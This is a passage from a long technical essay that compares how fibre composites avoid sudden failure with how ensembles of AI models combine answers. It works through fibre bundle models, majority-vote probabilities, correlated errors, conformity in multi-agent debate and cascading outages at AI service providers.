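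Composites can also avoid breaking all at once if fibres split away from the rest before they break. Wisnom and colleagues show a carbon–epoxy strip that failed gradually when bent and ended up looking like a brush. Small bundles of fibres split away at the stretched surface, so when they broke they did not overload the fibres beneath. Those deeper fibres were also under less stress already, as in Clegg's bent laminate. Both effects are weaker when a composite is pulled straight.

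*Disentangling Lengthscales in Disordered Fracture* (2026) reports that it is still not fully understood how variation in strength and load sharing combine in real materials. It models a material as a network of electrical fuses, in which current stands for load and each fuse blows at a different current. Small notches hardly affect the network's strength, but notches longer than a characteristic length weaken it as ordinary crack theory predicts.

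### Weak fibres side by side

So far, we have treated each fibre's strength as independent of its neighbours' strength. In many materials, neighbouring fibres have similar strengths, because whatever weakened one probably affected those around it. In *Failure modes of complex materials with spatially-correlated mechanical properties*, Faillettaz and Or (2013) tested what difference this makes. To study landslides and avalanches, they used fibre bundles arranged in square grids of 4,096 to 262,144 fibres.

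They gave the fibres random strengths between 0 and 1, then rearranged them so that fibres of similar strength lay together in patches. The patches ranged from a single fibre to about 32 fibres across. Every arrangement contained the same fibres, so any difference in the result had to come from their positions.

Under equal sharing, the rearrangement had no effect, because a broken fibre's load goes to all the survivors wherever they are. Under local sharing it had a large effect, because when a weak fibre broke, its load went to neighbours that were probably weak too, and they broke in turn. Each doubling of the patch size lowered the average stress on the surviving fibres at collapse by nearly 40 per cent. With large patches, as few as 4 per cent of the fibres had broken when the bundle collapsed, so there was little warning.

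The number of neighbours also mattered. When the strengths were placed at random, a bundle whose fibres shared load with eight neighbours was as strong as one with equal sharing, and had suffered as much damage by the time it collapsed. With four neighbours, the bundle collapsed at about half that load. But large patches made even the eight-neighbour bundle break suddenly. A composite with a wide spread of strengths can therefore still fail all at once if its weak fibres are grouped together and the load they drop passes only to nearby fibres.

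Sharing load equally among the fibres protects a bundle only against bad positioning. If a manufacturing fault gave all the fibres nearly the same strength, the bundle would still collapse at the first break.

### Mixing carbon and glass

One way to widen the spread is to use two kinds of fibre. Suppose a bundle shares its load equally among weak fibres that all break at a load of 0.4 and strong ones that all break at 1. When the weak fibres break, the strong ones must carry the whole load, which they can do only if fewer than 60 per cent of the fibres were weak. If half were weak, the load on each strong fibre jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 and the bundle holds, but if 70 per cent were weak, the load would have to jump to 1.33, so the bundle collapses.

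*Brittle to quasibrittle transition in a compound fiber bundle* (2019) examines a version in which strengths vary within each group. The load at which the bundle fails depends on the spread of strengths within the groups, the gap between the groups and the proportion of fibres in each. In *Stability in fiber bundle model* (2017), some fibres are unbreakable. They make the bundle stronger and its failure less abrupt, and fewer are needed when the other fibres vary more in strength.

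Makers of hybrid composites do something similar with carbon and glass. Carbon fibres are stiffer than glass but break at a lower strain, which is the stretch as a percentage of the original length, so they break first when a hybrid stretches. Near a break the glass carries the load, but the matrix passes part of it back into the carbon on either side. A short distance away, the carbon is as heavily loaded as before, so it can break again at its next weakest point. A layer of carbon can break into many short pieces this way, which is called fragmentation.

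During fragmentation, the hybrid stretches considerably with little or no increase in load, much as a metal does when it yields. This behaviour is called pseudo-ductility. Unlike the metal, the hybrid deforms by accumulating damage, so it is less stiff when reloaded.

Adding carbon to glass is not enough to make a composite break gradually. In early tests by Hayashi, the load dropped sharply when the carbon broke, probably because the carbon peeled away from the glass over a large area. Bunsell and Harris got a more gradual failure from a single layer of carbon between two of glass than from a double layer. Aveston and Sillwood spread bundles of 10,000 carbon fibres into strips 150 mm wide, and the carbon broke up very gradually, leaving small, closely spaced cracks.

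Griffith's energy balance explains these results. A break in a thicker carbon layer releases more energy per square millimetre of interface. Peeling the layer off the glass uses a fixed amount of energy per square millimetre, so the peeling can continue only if the layer is thick enough to release that much. Czel and Wisnom, in *Demonstration of pseudo-ductility in high performance glass-epoxy composites*, used this kind of calculation to find the critical thickness. For typical high-strength carbon and glass in epoxy, it is about 0.06 mm. A tougher interface raises the limit, and researchers have made pseudo-ductile hybrids with carbon layers about 0.1 mm thick by adding thin films of epoxy between the layers.

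When the carbon layers are thin, the glass on either side also makes it harder for breaks in the carbon to join into the kind of cluster Zweben described. A single carbon layer 0.03 mm thick can therefore stretch up to 20 per cent further before it breaks than carbon in a thick block.

Gradual failure also requires enough glass. In *Damage analysis of pseudo-ductile thin-ply UD hybrid composites*, Jalalvand, Czél and Wisnom calculate separately the stresses needed to fragment the carbon, peel it off the glass and break the whole hybrid. Whichever needs the least stress happens first, and failure can be gradual only if that is fragmentation of the carbon.

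One laminate in Wisnom and colleagues' review had a carbon layer 0.058 mm thick, just under the critical thickness, between two glass layers of 0.155 mm each. Carbon made up about 16 per cent of the laminate's thickness. If the carbon layer was twice as stiff as the glass, a break right across it would have raised the stress in the glass beside the break by about 37 per cent. With equal thicknesses of carbon and glass, the stress would have tripled.

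The laminate's stress-strain curve had a smooth, wide plateau as the carbon fragmented, and the pseudo-ductile strain reached 1.23 per cent. This is the strain at final failure minus the strain the laminate would have had at the same stress if it had kept its original stiffness. In a strip one metre long, it is 12.3 mm of extra stretch.

### The price of a gradual break

Hybrids with a larger pseudo-ductile strain generally begin to yield at a lower stress. Among the carbon–glass hybrids that Wisnom and colleagues compare, one reached a pseudo-ductile strain of 2.64 per cent but began to yield at 520 MPa. Another reached only 0.80 per cent but had its plateau at 1,358 MPa. A designer who wants to keep the load below the point where damage starts can therefore use much less of the first hybrid's strain than its total at failure suggests.

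Adding more of a stiff carbon fibre can make a hybrid both stiffer and more pseudo-ductile, though stiffer carbon tends to break at a lower strain, so damage begins earlier. Past a certain proportion of carbon, the hybrid fails suddenly again, because either the glass cannot carry the load when the carbon breaks or the layers peel apart. Pseudo-ductile strain is greatest close to this limit, but designers have to stay some distance from it because small variations in thickness or strength could make the failure sudden.

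A hybrid that has started to fragment can carry load long enough to allow a repair, but not indefinitely. In one set of tests, intact carbon–glass hybrids survived 100,000 loading cycles at 80 per cent of their yield strain without damage. In hybrids that had begun to fragment before the cycling started, the carbon layers peeled off completely after a few thousand cycles at 90 per cent of the yield stress, or a few tens of thousands at 70 per cent.

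How a composite fails also depends on the direction of the load. Hybrids with thin layers of high-strength carbon on a glass core fragmented gradually when bending stretched the carbon, but failed suddenly, with no visible damage beforehand, when bending compressed it. Stiffer carbon fibres tend to break under compression, whereas most other fibres buckle. Suwarta, Wisnom and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-ductile compressive behaviour of unidirectional thin-ply carbon /glass fibre-epoxy hybrid composites*, obtained gradual failure under compression by placing thin layers of this stiffer carbon between layers of glass.

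## What would have to correspond between a composite and an ensemble

Brittle parts can make a composite that fails gradually, provided that their strengths, proportions and arrangement are right. The argument that an ensemble of AI models could do the same has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many small failures replace one large one.
2. The system absorbs each small failure before it reaches the whole.
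3. Different components fail under different conditions.
4. One component's failure does not spread to the others.
5. Therefore the whole fails gracefully.

Even composites only sometimes meet these premises. When a carbon–epoxy bar snaps, for example, the breaks have spread from fibre to fibre. The conclusion also goes beyond the premises. If all four are true, performance should fall slowly and damage should stay where it began, but they don't limit the worst case or provide a warning. An ensemble that recommends drug doses could outvote thousands of scattered errors, but on the one question that all its members get wrong, it could still recommend a fatal dose with no sign of uncertainty.

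### A counterpart for each part

| In a composite | Proposed counterpart | What matches | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre | Member | One can fail while the others still work | A broken fibre stays broken, but a model can be wrong once and right the next time |
| Interface | The vote, and the separation between members | Both can stop a failure from going further | A vote absorbs no energy |
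| Load | The question | It tests every component | Fibres divide a load, but each member faces the whole question |
| Crack | A wrong answer | It starts in one place and can ruin the whole | A crack can drive itself forward, but a wrong answer does nothing to members that never see it |

Fibres and member models are the closest match, but an ensemble needs members that go wrong on different questions, whereas a bundle only needs fibres that break at different loads. All the fibres in a bundle face the same kind of stress, and some can bear more of it than others, so any load per fibre that breaks the strongest would break all the rest. The bundle can still fail gradually, because the strong fibres go on carrying load after the weak ones break. If models were ranked in the same way, the others would also get wrong every question that the best member got wrong. A vote could then never beat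 the best member, and would do worse whenever weaker members outvoted the best one.

The interface has two possible counterparts because it both deflects cracks and absorbs energy as fibres slide. A vote stops a wrong answer from becoming the ensemble's answer, but it absorbs nothing. In an ensemble of five, three correct members can outvote two wrong ones on any number of questions without using anything up. Resistance also doesn't build up as it does when fibres bridge a crack. If three of the five give the same wrong answer, the vote returns that answer.

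A closer candidate for a weak interface comes from simulated robots. In *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, Hein and Bongard (2026) trained 100 bodies made of springs to move to the right, each with its own shape and controller. They then used weak or strong connectors to join the bodies in pairs, either two copies of one body or two different ones. On ice, sand, slopes and nine other unfamiliar surfaces or conditions, every kind of pair moved less far than on flat ground. Pairs of different bodies joined by weak connectors performed best, provided the connectors had been trained on such pairs. But these connectors had learned to alter the worse body's movement more than the better one's. A resin bond does not do this, so the connectors may resemble a weak interface only in being weak.

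Outvoting an error also does no damage to an ensemble, so ensembles have no equivalent of fatigue. Carbon–glass hybrids that had begun to fragment failed after a few thousand cycles at high load, but an ensemble works just as well after outvoting a thousand errors. Lost stiffness can reveal a composite's past damage to an inspector, whereas an ensemble's outvoted errors leave no trace unless someone records the votes.

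Load is the weakest match between a composite and an ensemble. Surviving fibres have to take over the load of broken ones, whereas each member of a five-model vote answers the whole question whether or not the other four are running. Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues (2025) used this in *MEL*, with small models that ran on separate servers. While all the servers worked, one of them combined the models' partial results. When a server failed, a surviving model answered alone, and the system kept 95.6 per cent of the full ensemble's accuracy. The surviving model's task was no harder than before, although Gudipaty and colleagues had to train the models to work both alone and together.

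Separate members can still fail together when the same thing misleads all of them, such as an error in a textbook they all trained on. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Unlike a crack, it does not spread from one member to another. Its nearest equivalent in a composite is a manufacturing fault that leaves every fibre with the same weakness.

### Can the comparison do without energy?

A defender of the comparison can concede all this and drop energy from the argument. They can still say that composites and ensembles both have many small, scattered failures that do not happen together, instead of one total failure. The fibre bundle model supports this reply because it separates gradual from sudden failure without using fracture energy. Faillettaz and Or have even applied it to landslides.

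The reply answers the objection about energy but not the one about load. The bundle's results depend on what happens to the load after a fibre breaks. When ensemble members answer separately, nothing corresponds to that load, and the comparison shows only that independent failures rarely coincide. That is useful to know, but it is true of independent failures in general, so the composite adds little. The comparison could add more where something does pass from a failed component to the others.

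### Models that read each other's answers

Many systems let models read one another's answers and revise their own, a procedure known as debate, but this can let a wrong answer spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this spread in groups of agents, here meaning language models that work on a task by exchanging messages. It finds a threshold like the one for chains of breaks in a fibre bundle. When an indicator of how readily errors spread exceeds one, a single error can spread rapidly through the group.

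When a fibre breaks, its neighbours divide its load. If it was carrying 10 newtons, five neighbours would each gain 2 newtons, while fifty would each gain only 0.2. But when an agent announces a wrong figure, each reader gets the whole error, however many readers there are. The advice from fibre bundles therefore no longer holds. Fibres are safer when they share load with more neighbours, while *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that more connections between models, and less reliance on their own views, lead to more wrong answers held with high confidence.

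*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured how much models conform. It gave hard problems in mathematics and other technical subjects to teams of ten copies of one model. In a debate, each copy answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the other nine. In a control, each copy revised its answer without seeing anyone else's. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as the control, and its accuracy was equal or lower. The rate at which copies adopted the most common answer reached 85.5 per cent in one setting, and it was already high when each copy read only two others. Teams also lost correct answers. In the worst case, the share of problems that at least one copy had solved was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share that the team's vote got right. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 may conform less.

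Agreement can also grow without much gain in accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested debate among models on rough numerical estimates. On two sets of questions, debate narrowed the spread of the answers by 84 and 61 per cent but reduced the total error by only 5.5 and 8.0 per cent.

These experiments do not show how much of the convergence comes from reading others and how much would have happened anyway. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated the two. They gave 25 copies of a small model different roles and opinions, and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. They also ran the same 25 with each copy seeing only its own earlier replies. Even alone, the copies lost 44 per cent of their variance in opinion on average. But the groups ended with less variance than the isolated copies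 in 98 of 108 runs, and in 53 runs every copy that still held a view was on the same side. Three sets of instructions for preserving disagreement mostly delayed the collapse by about one round. The experiment shows a loss of independence, but it could not measure accuracy because the topics had no right answers.

Mixing different models seems to slow agreement without necessarily improving the result. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, mixed groups took longer to agree than uniform ones, but the accuracy of what they agreed on depended on which model was in the majority. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), group members had to coordinate their guesses using feedback. Copies of one model sometimes made identical guesses. Mixing models made the guesses more varied, but the groups performed no better.

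*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested six ways to make models less likely to conform to wrong answers. Each model answered alone and was then told that several other models unanimously disagreed. The more a method reduced conformity to wrong answers, the less likely models were to accept correct ones. How readily a model changes its answer is perhaps the best counterpart to bond strength in a composite. A strong bond passes load back into a broken fibre but can also let a crack run through the material. Models that respond to each other's answers can correct each other's mistakes, which fibres cannot do, but they also pass on mistakes in the same way.

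### Errors in a chain of agents

Some systems connect agents in a chain, each working from what the previous one wrote. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents to write financial reports: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. In one example, the researcher gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the report.

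Singh and Pawar planted 346 such errors after the first stage. With no checks, 60.7 per cent survived into the final report. When an automatic checker examined the numbers at every handoff and passed on corrections, 16.2 per cent survived. Checking only at the end left 58.4 per cent, but this comparison is weak because the final check could only flag errors, not correct them. Better evidence that early checks matter comes from a test in which the language model GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the sources. It spotted 72.0 per cent of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9 per cent in the reviewer's.

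A check at a handoff does roughly what a graphite layer does in Clegg's laminate. But a crack in the laminate has to start again at every layer, whereas nearly all the benefit in the chain came from the first check. It caught 75.4 per cent of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9 per cent. If the checks had missed errors independently, their individual rates imply that together they would have caught about 89 per cent. All three used the same checker, on text in which the original figure was increasingly hard to recognise, so the later checks usually missed the same errors as the first.

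### When users move to another provider

The nearest thing to a fibre's load is an AI service's traffic. When one service fails, many of its users go elsewhere. Suppose three services each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 140. If one fails and its users divide equally between the other two, which is equal load sharing, each now receives 150 and also fails. The three services collapse together because they have the same small margin. With four services, the remaining three would receive about 133 each, which is within their capacity. Unlike fibres, services can turn some requests away and keep serving the rest.

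Something like this may have happened on a small scale in June 2024. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that a surge in requests put the search service Perplexity over capacity while ChatGPT was down. The surge may have come from displaced ChatGPT users, though it could have had other causes. Users can also move without an outage. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes Claude failing as people joined a boycott of ChatGPT, and suggests that the influx may have contributed.

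In a larger case, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, errors began at Claude at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and at Grok at 6:30. ChatGPT's trouble started at around 7:43, more than an hour later, as one would expect if users of the other two had overloaded it.

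The companies gave other explanations. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed at around 8:17, and that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to the partners who use it. Neither Xinhua nor CircleID reports a confirmed common cause, and CircleID leaves open both coincidence and a hidden dependency. An ensemble with one model from each company would have had trouble reaching each of them for about half an hour, however different their answers were.

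Shared causes are easier to establish inside one company. OpenAI (2026) traced an incident on 25 July to a configuration update that disrupted an internal service for authentication and other functions. ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the platform through which other companies use OpenAI's models all had errors. In a separate incident, OpenAI found that one internal service had repeatedly opened connections to a system that others depended on, which used up shared capacity and degraded several products. In that case load did pass from one component to others, but by a route that users could not see. An ensemble run entirely on OpenAI's models would have been exposed to both incidents.

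### A rival comparison from ecology

Ecologists have a different account of how variety protects a system. If two grasses feed the same cattle, and one grows well in wet years and the other in dry years, the cattle can still eat when either grass fails. Having ten grasses instead of one would add little protection if all ten were sensitive to drought. Ecologists use the term response diversity for the variation in how species that do the same job respond to the same change. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change*, which credits the concept to Elmqvist and colleagues, explains that if all the species that do the same job have similar traits, a disturbance can be expected to affect them all in the same way.

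In *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on turf from 39 German grasslands. They cut each piece into four, moved the 156 quarters to one garden, and varied how often they mowed them and whether they fertilised them. They used an index based on reflected light to measure how well the vegetation functioned. Over two years, the index changed less in plots with higher response diversity, but those plots also tended to lose more species without replacing them. The plots differed in response diversity from the start because of how farmers had used the land, so other inherited differences may have contributed. Pitzer and colleagues also note that earlier studies found effects ranging from positive to none.

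Response diversity is a better analogy than a fibre composite for an ensemble whose members answer separately. Like a vote, it requires components that do the same job but respond differently to the same difficulty. It does not require a crack, friction or a load that passes between neighbours. It also shows that variety is useful only in relation to a particular disturbance. For example, two image classifiers might fail on different blurred photographs but both fail on every photograph taken at night.

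Tieman and Markou (2026) apply the idea directly to ensembles in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected replies from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and used how well pairs of replies compress together to measure how differently the models construct their text. From all 501,942 possible groups of five, they picked the 200 most diverse by this measure and compared them with random groups of similar accuracy. On ten sets of test questions, the diverse groups' majority votes were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for the random groups, and correct on 72.4%, compared with 71.6%. The remaining questions had no majority answer. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers, so the kind of diversity mattered. The gain is modest, which Tieman and Markou attribute partly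 to the limited diversity among the 38 models.

The ecological comparison is also inexact. In a meadow, grasses that do well can grow into the space that others leave, so a gain in one species makes up for a loss in another. *Combining field experiments and predictive models* describes this compensation as the source of the insurance effect in pastures. The members of a voting ensemble don't improve when another member fails, although a router could send more questions to those still performing well. Response diversity also helps less when one component's failure causes others to fail. To predict whether overloaded services will fail one after another, an engineer needs to know their spare capacity and where users will go when one fails, and the fibre bundle model is a better guide to that.

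## When a vote cancels an error, and when it cannot

When the members of an ensemble answer separately, how much a vote helps depends only on which questions each member gets wrong and how often members get the same questions wrong. Probability theory can then give exact results, some of which predate computers.

### Condorcet's majority

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions in modern form. Voters choose between two answers, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The voters are also independent, so learning that one is wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows.

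Take three models, each wrong on a share *e* = 10% of yes-or-no questions. The vote is wrong if two of them are wrong or if all three are. The probability that a given two are wrong and the third is right is *e*²(1 − *e*), and there are three ways to choose the two, so

wrong votes = 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

The figure is about 0.9 per cent with five models and 0.3 per cent with seven. The effect reverses if the models are wrong more than half the time. If three models are each wrong on 60 per cent of questions, their vote is wrong on 65 per cent.

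Yes-or-no questions are the hardest case for a vote, because members that are wrong always agree. When there are more possible answers, two correct members out of five can win if the other three each give a different wrong answer. The calculations here use yes-or-no questions unless otherwise noted.

Independence is a hard assumption to satisfy. Jurors who vote in secret cannot influence each other, but they have all heard the same witnesses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If a witness lied convincingly, every juror is more likely to be wrong.

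### Adding a shared cause

Now suppose that 5 per cent of questions defeat every model, as an error in a shared textbook might. On the other 95 per cent, the models' errors are independent. If each model is still wrong on 10 per cent of questions overall, its error rate on the other questions must be 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 per cent. A vote of three is wrong on 0.8 per cent of those, so in total

wrong votes = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%

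The vote is wrong about twice as often as before, although each model is just as accurate. Adding models reduces only the second term, so the total cannot fall below 5 per cent however many are added.

A shared cause can also make every model more likely to be wrong on some questions without making them all wrong. Suppose that on 5 per cent of questions each model is wrong 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that its overall error rate is still 10 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result.

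| Members | Independent errors | 5% of questions defeat every model | 5% of questions mislead each model 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 101 | almost 0 | 5.0% | 4.9% |

In the last column, seven members do better than 101. A small vote sometimes gets a misleading question right by luck, but a large one almost never does. A very large vote is generally right only as often as the circumstances its members share favour the correct answer. Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to make errors coincide, and Eckhardt and Lee built a theory of software failure on this fact in the 1980s.

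When all the models get some of the same questions wrong, most of the mistakes left after a vote are unanimous, because voting corrects most of the errors on which members disagree. All members agree on 87 per cent of the remaining mistakes in a three-member ensemble, and on over 97 per cent in a five-member ensemble.

The error correlation between two models is usually calculated from *J*, the share of questions on which both are wrong. In the example where 5 per cent of questions defeat every model, *J* is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3 per cent. If both models have the error rate *e*, the correlation is

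*c* = (*J* − *e*²) / [*e*(1 − *e*)] = (0.053 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.47

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two models are wrong on exactly the same questions.

### The most that choosing an answer can achieve

Let β be the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every member is wrong. On those questions, a rule that picks one of the members' answers must pick a wrong one. At best, it is right on all the others, so

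accuracy ≤ 1 − β

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this ceiling to votes, weighted votes, routers and cascades, and also to debate if the final answer is one that some member gave. Only a router that always picks a correct member when there is one would reach the ceiling on every set of questions.

If the best member has accuracy *B*, such a rule can improve on it by at most 1 − β − *B*, which is the best member's error rate minus β. When all the models get the same 5 per cent of questions wrong, the limit is therefore 5 percentage points, and a vote of three already gains 4.2 of them.

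A low β does not guarantee an accurate vote. In the example with misleading questions, an ensemble of seven has a β of only 0.14 per cent, so a perfect router would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the vote is right 96.4 per cent of the time. On most of the misleading questions, at least one member answers correctly, but the correct members are usually in the minority. Closing the gap would require some way of telling which member to trust.

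The share of marked questions that every member gets wrong is an estimate of β. If an ensemble fails completely on 10 questions out of 200, the estimate is 5 per cent, but the sample is small, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 9 per cent. If the best member is right 95 per cent of the time, the ensemble can gain at most 2.6 percentage points over it, even if β is only 2.4 per cent. Chen recommends doing this calculation before building a router. The sample has to resemble the questions that the ensemble will face, and any mistakes in the answer key will inflate the estimate.

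The ceiling does not apply to a rule that can return an answer no member chose. Suppose one model gives options X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The first chooses X and the second Z, but Y has the highest average. If Y is correct, averaging gives the right answer even though both models are wrong. A model that reads the members' drafts and writes a new answer can also exceed 1 − β.

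### What pairs of models cannot reveal

Researchers commonly report the average error correlation between pairs of models. Together with the error rates, this correlation determines β for two models, but Chen shows that it does not for three or more, using an example equivalent to the table below. For each of two ensembles, the table lists which of the members A, B and C are wrong on each of four questions.

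| Question | Wrong in ensemble 1 | Wrong in ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both ensembles, every model is wrong on two questions out of four, and every pair is wrong together on one. This is the rate expected by chance, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But β is zero in ensemble 1 and 25 per cent in ensemble 2. Error rates and pairwise correlations alone are therefore not enough to distinguish the two ensembles.

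Ensemble 1 has the higher ceiling, so it would do better with a perfect router. Ensemble 2 does better with a vote, because its majority is right on three questions and ensemble 1's is right on only one.

The uncertainty remains when the models are more accurate. Three models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.47 between every pair, could have a β anywhere from 0.5 to 5.3 per cent. In larger ensembles, more probabilities are undetermined. Ten models can be right or wrong in 1,024 different combinations. Their error rates and pairwise correlations give only 55 numbers, so 968 of the combinations' probabilities can still vary, within limits.

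### Two accounts of shared difficulty

To get from pairs to larger groups, researchers have to assume something about how errors combine. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that shared difficulty is a matter of degree. In their account, each question gives each model a hidden score,

score = √*ρ* *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) *ξ*

Here *U* is how easy the question is for all the models, and *ξ* is luck, which is separate for each model. Both are drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score the models share. A model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold, chosen so that its overall error rate is *e*. Statisticians call this a Gaussian copula.

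Once *U* is fixed, the models' errors are independent. A very large vote is therefore wrong whenever the question is hard enough to make each model more likely wrong than right. Turkmen and colleagues calculate how often that happens:

lowest possible share of wrong votes = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √*ρ*)

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With *e* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.76, Φ⁻¹(*e*) is −1.28. Dividing by √0.76 gives −1.47, so the floor is Φ(−1.47), or about 7%.

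A correlation of 0.76 makes each pair of models wrong together on 5.3 per cent of questions, as in the shared-cause example. It is much higher than 0.47 because it is between hidden scores, not between right and wrong answers. Using 0.47 in the formula would wrongly give a floor of about 3 per cent. Chen reports making the same kind of mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, where it turned a 2.5-fold discrepancy into a 32-fold one.

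Chen's objection to the copula concerns β. Under the copula, each model has some chance of answering even the hardest question correctly, so with enough models at least one will. If there are questions that no model can answer correctly, adding models does not help with those questions. The table compares the two accounts at identical error rates and pairwise correlations.

| Members | β if 5% of questions defeat every model | β under the Gaussian copula |
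|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Under the copula, a vote of three is wrong on 8.5 per cent of questions, compared with 5.8 per cent in the shared-cause example, and a very large vote is wrong on 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. Chen describes the finding about β as the opposite of Turkmen and colleagues' conclusion. But the floor Turkmen and colleagues describe is a lower limit on a vote's error rate, and it can be correct even if the copula underestimates β.

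The remaining disagreement is about whether the copula describes real models. Turkmen and colleagues fitted it to 12 language models answering yes-or-no medical questions, and it closely reproduced how often any given number of models were wrong together. Chen fitted it to every pair among 67 models on open-ended mathematics problems. There it predicted less than half the observed β, though the observed value is based on only 17 problems. Both results could be right, because Chen found that the shortfall grows with the number of models. The copula may be adequate for predicting the votes of a small ensemble, but counting the questions that every model gets wrong is a safer way to find β.

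### How weaker members outvote a better one

For three models, a short formula gives the vote's gain over the best member. Let *B* be the best member's accuracy, *D* the share of questions that both members of a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and *F* the share that all three get wrong, which is β for an ensemble of three.

Adding up the joint errors of the three pairs gives 3*D*. This sum counts a question once if exactly two members are wrong, but three times if all three are, because such a question contains three wrong pairs. The vote makes only one mistake on it. Subtracting the two extra counts leaves the share of wrong votes, 3*D* − 2*F*, so

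gain = 1 − *B* − 3*D* + 2*F*

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) uses this formula to examine votes among language models and traces it to earlier work on combining classifiers. The plus sign before *F* means that, for a given number of joint errors between pairs, a vote loses less if they fall on the same questions, which is why ensemble 2 did better than ensemble 1. The sign does not mean that all-wrong questions are good for an ensemble. Pairwise correlation is also a poor guide to how well a vote will do. With error rates of 10 per cent and correlations of 0.47, a vote of three could be wrong on anything from 5.3 to 14.7 per cent of questions, so it could be much better than a single model or clearly worse.

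The formula also shows what happens when the members are unequal. Suppose the best member is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 70 per cent, with independent errors. The best member is wrong together with each of the others on 3 per cent of questions, and the other two are wrong together on 9 per cent, so 3*D* is 0.15. *F* is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.009. Then

gain = 1 − 0.9 − 0.15 + 0.018 = −0.032

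The vote is right only 86.8 per cent of the time, so the two weaker members make the system worse even though no errors are correlated. Kim divides the vote's effect on accuracy into rescue, when the other two members correct the best member's error, and harm, when they outvote its correct answer. Here rescue occurs on 4.9 per cent of questions and harm on 8.1 per cent. In Kim's three sets of test questions, harm was on average about three to four times as common as rescue.

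With independent errors, two equally accurate partners help the best member only if

[*w*/(1 − *w*)]² < *e*/(1 − *e*)

where *w* is their error rate and *e* is the best member's. A model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time benefits from partners that are wrong less than 25 per cent of the time. If it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, they have to be wrong less than about 9 per cent of the time.

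Correlation between the partners' errors makes the condition stricter. If each partner is wrong 15 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, voting with them raises a model's accuracy from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. If the partners are copies of each other, they always form a majority, and the vote's accuracy falls to 85 per cent.

Under equal load sharing, adding a fibre to a bundle never reduces the load the bundle can carry, however weak the fibre is. A weak fibre may contribute little or nothing, but it cannot pull against a strong one. Adding a weak model to an unweighted vote can make the result less accurate, because the weak model's vote counts as much as a strong model's even when it is wrong.

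Weighting the votes can prevent the harm. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, if errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely, the best weight for a member is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln[(1 − *e*)/*e*], where *e* is its error rate. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker models have a combined weight of 1.69, so they cannot outvote the stronger one, and the ensemble of three is exactly as accurate as the stronger model alone.

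Turkmen and colleagues also prove that, when errors are independent, the best group of any size consists of the most accurate models available. Choosing a less accurate model because it is different makes sense only when errors are correlated and the model avoids enough of the others' mistakes to make up for its own.

### Averaging numbers

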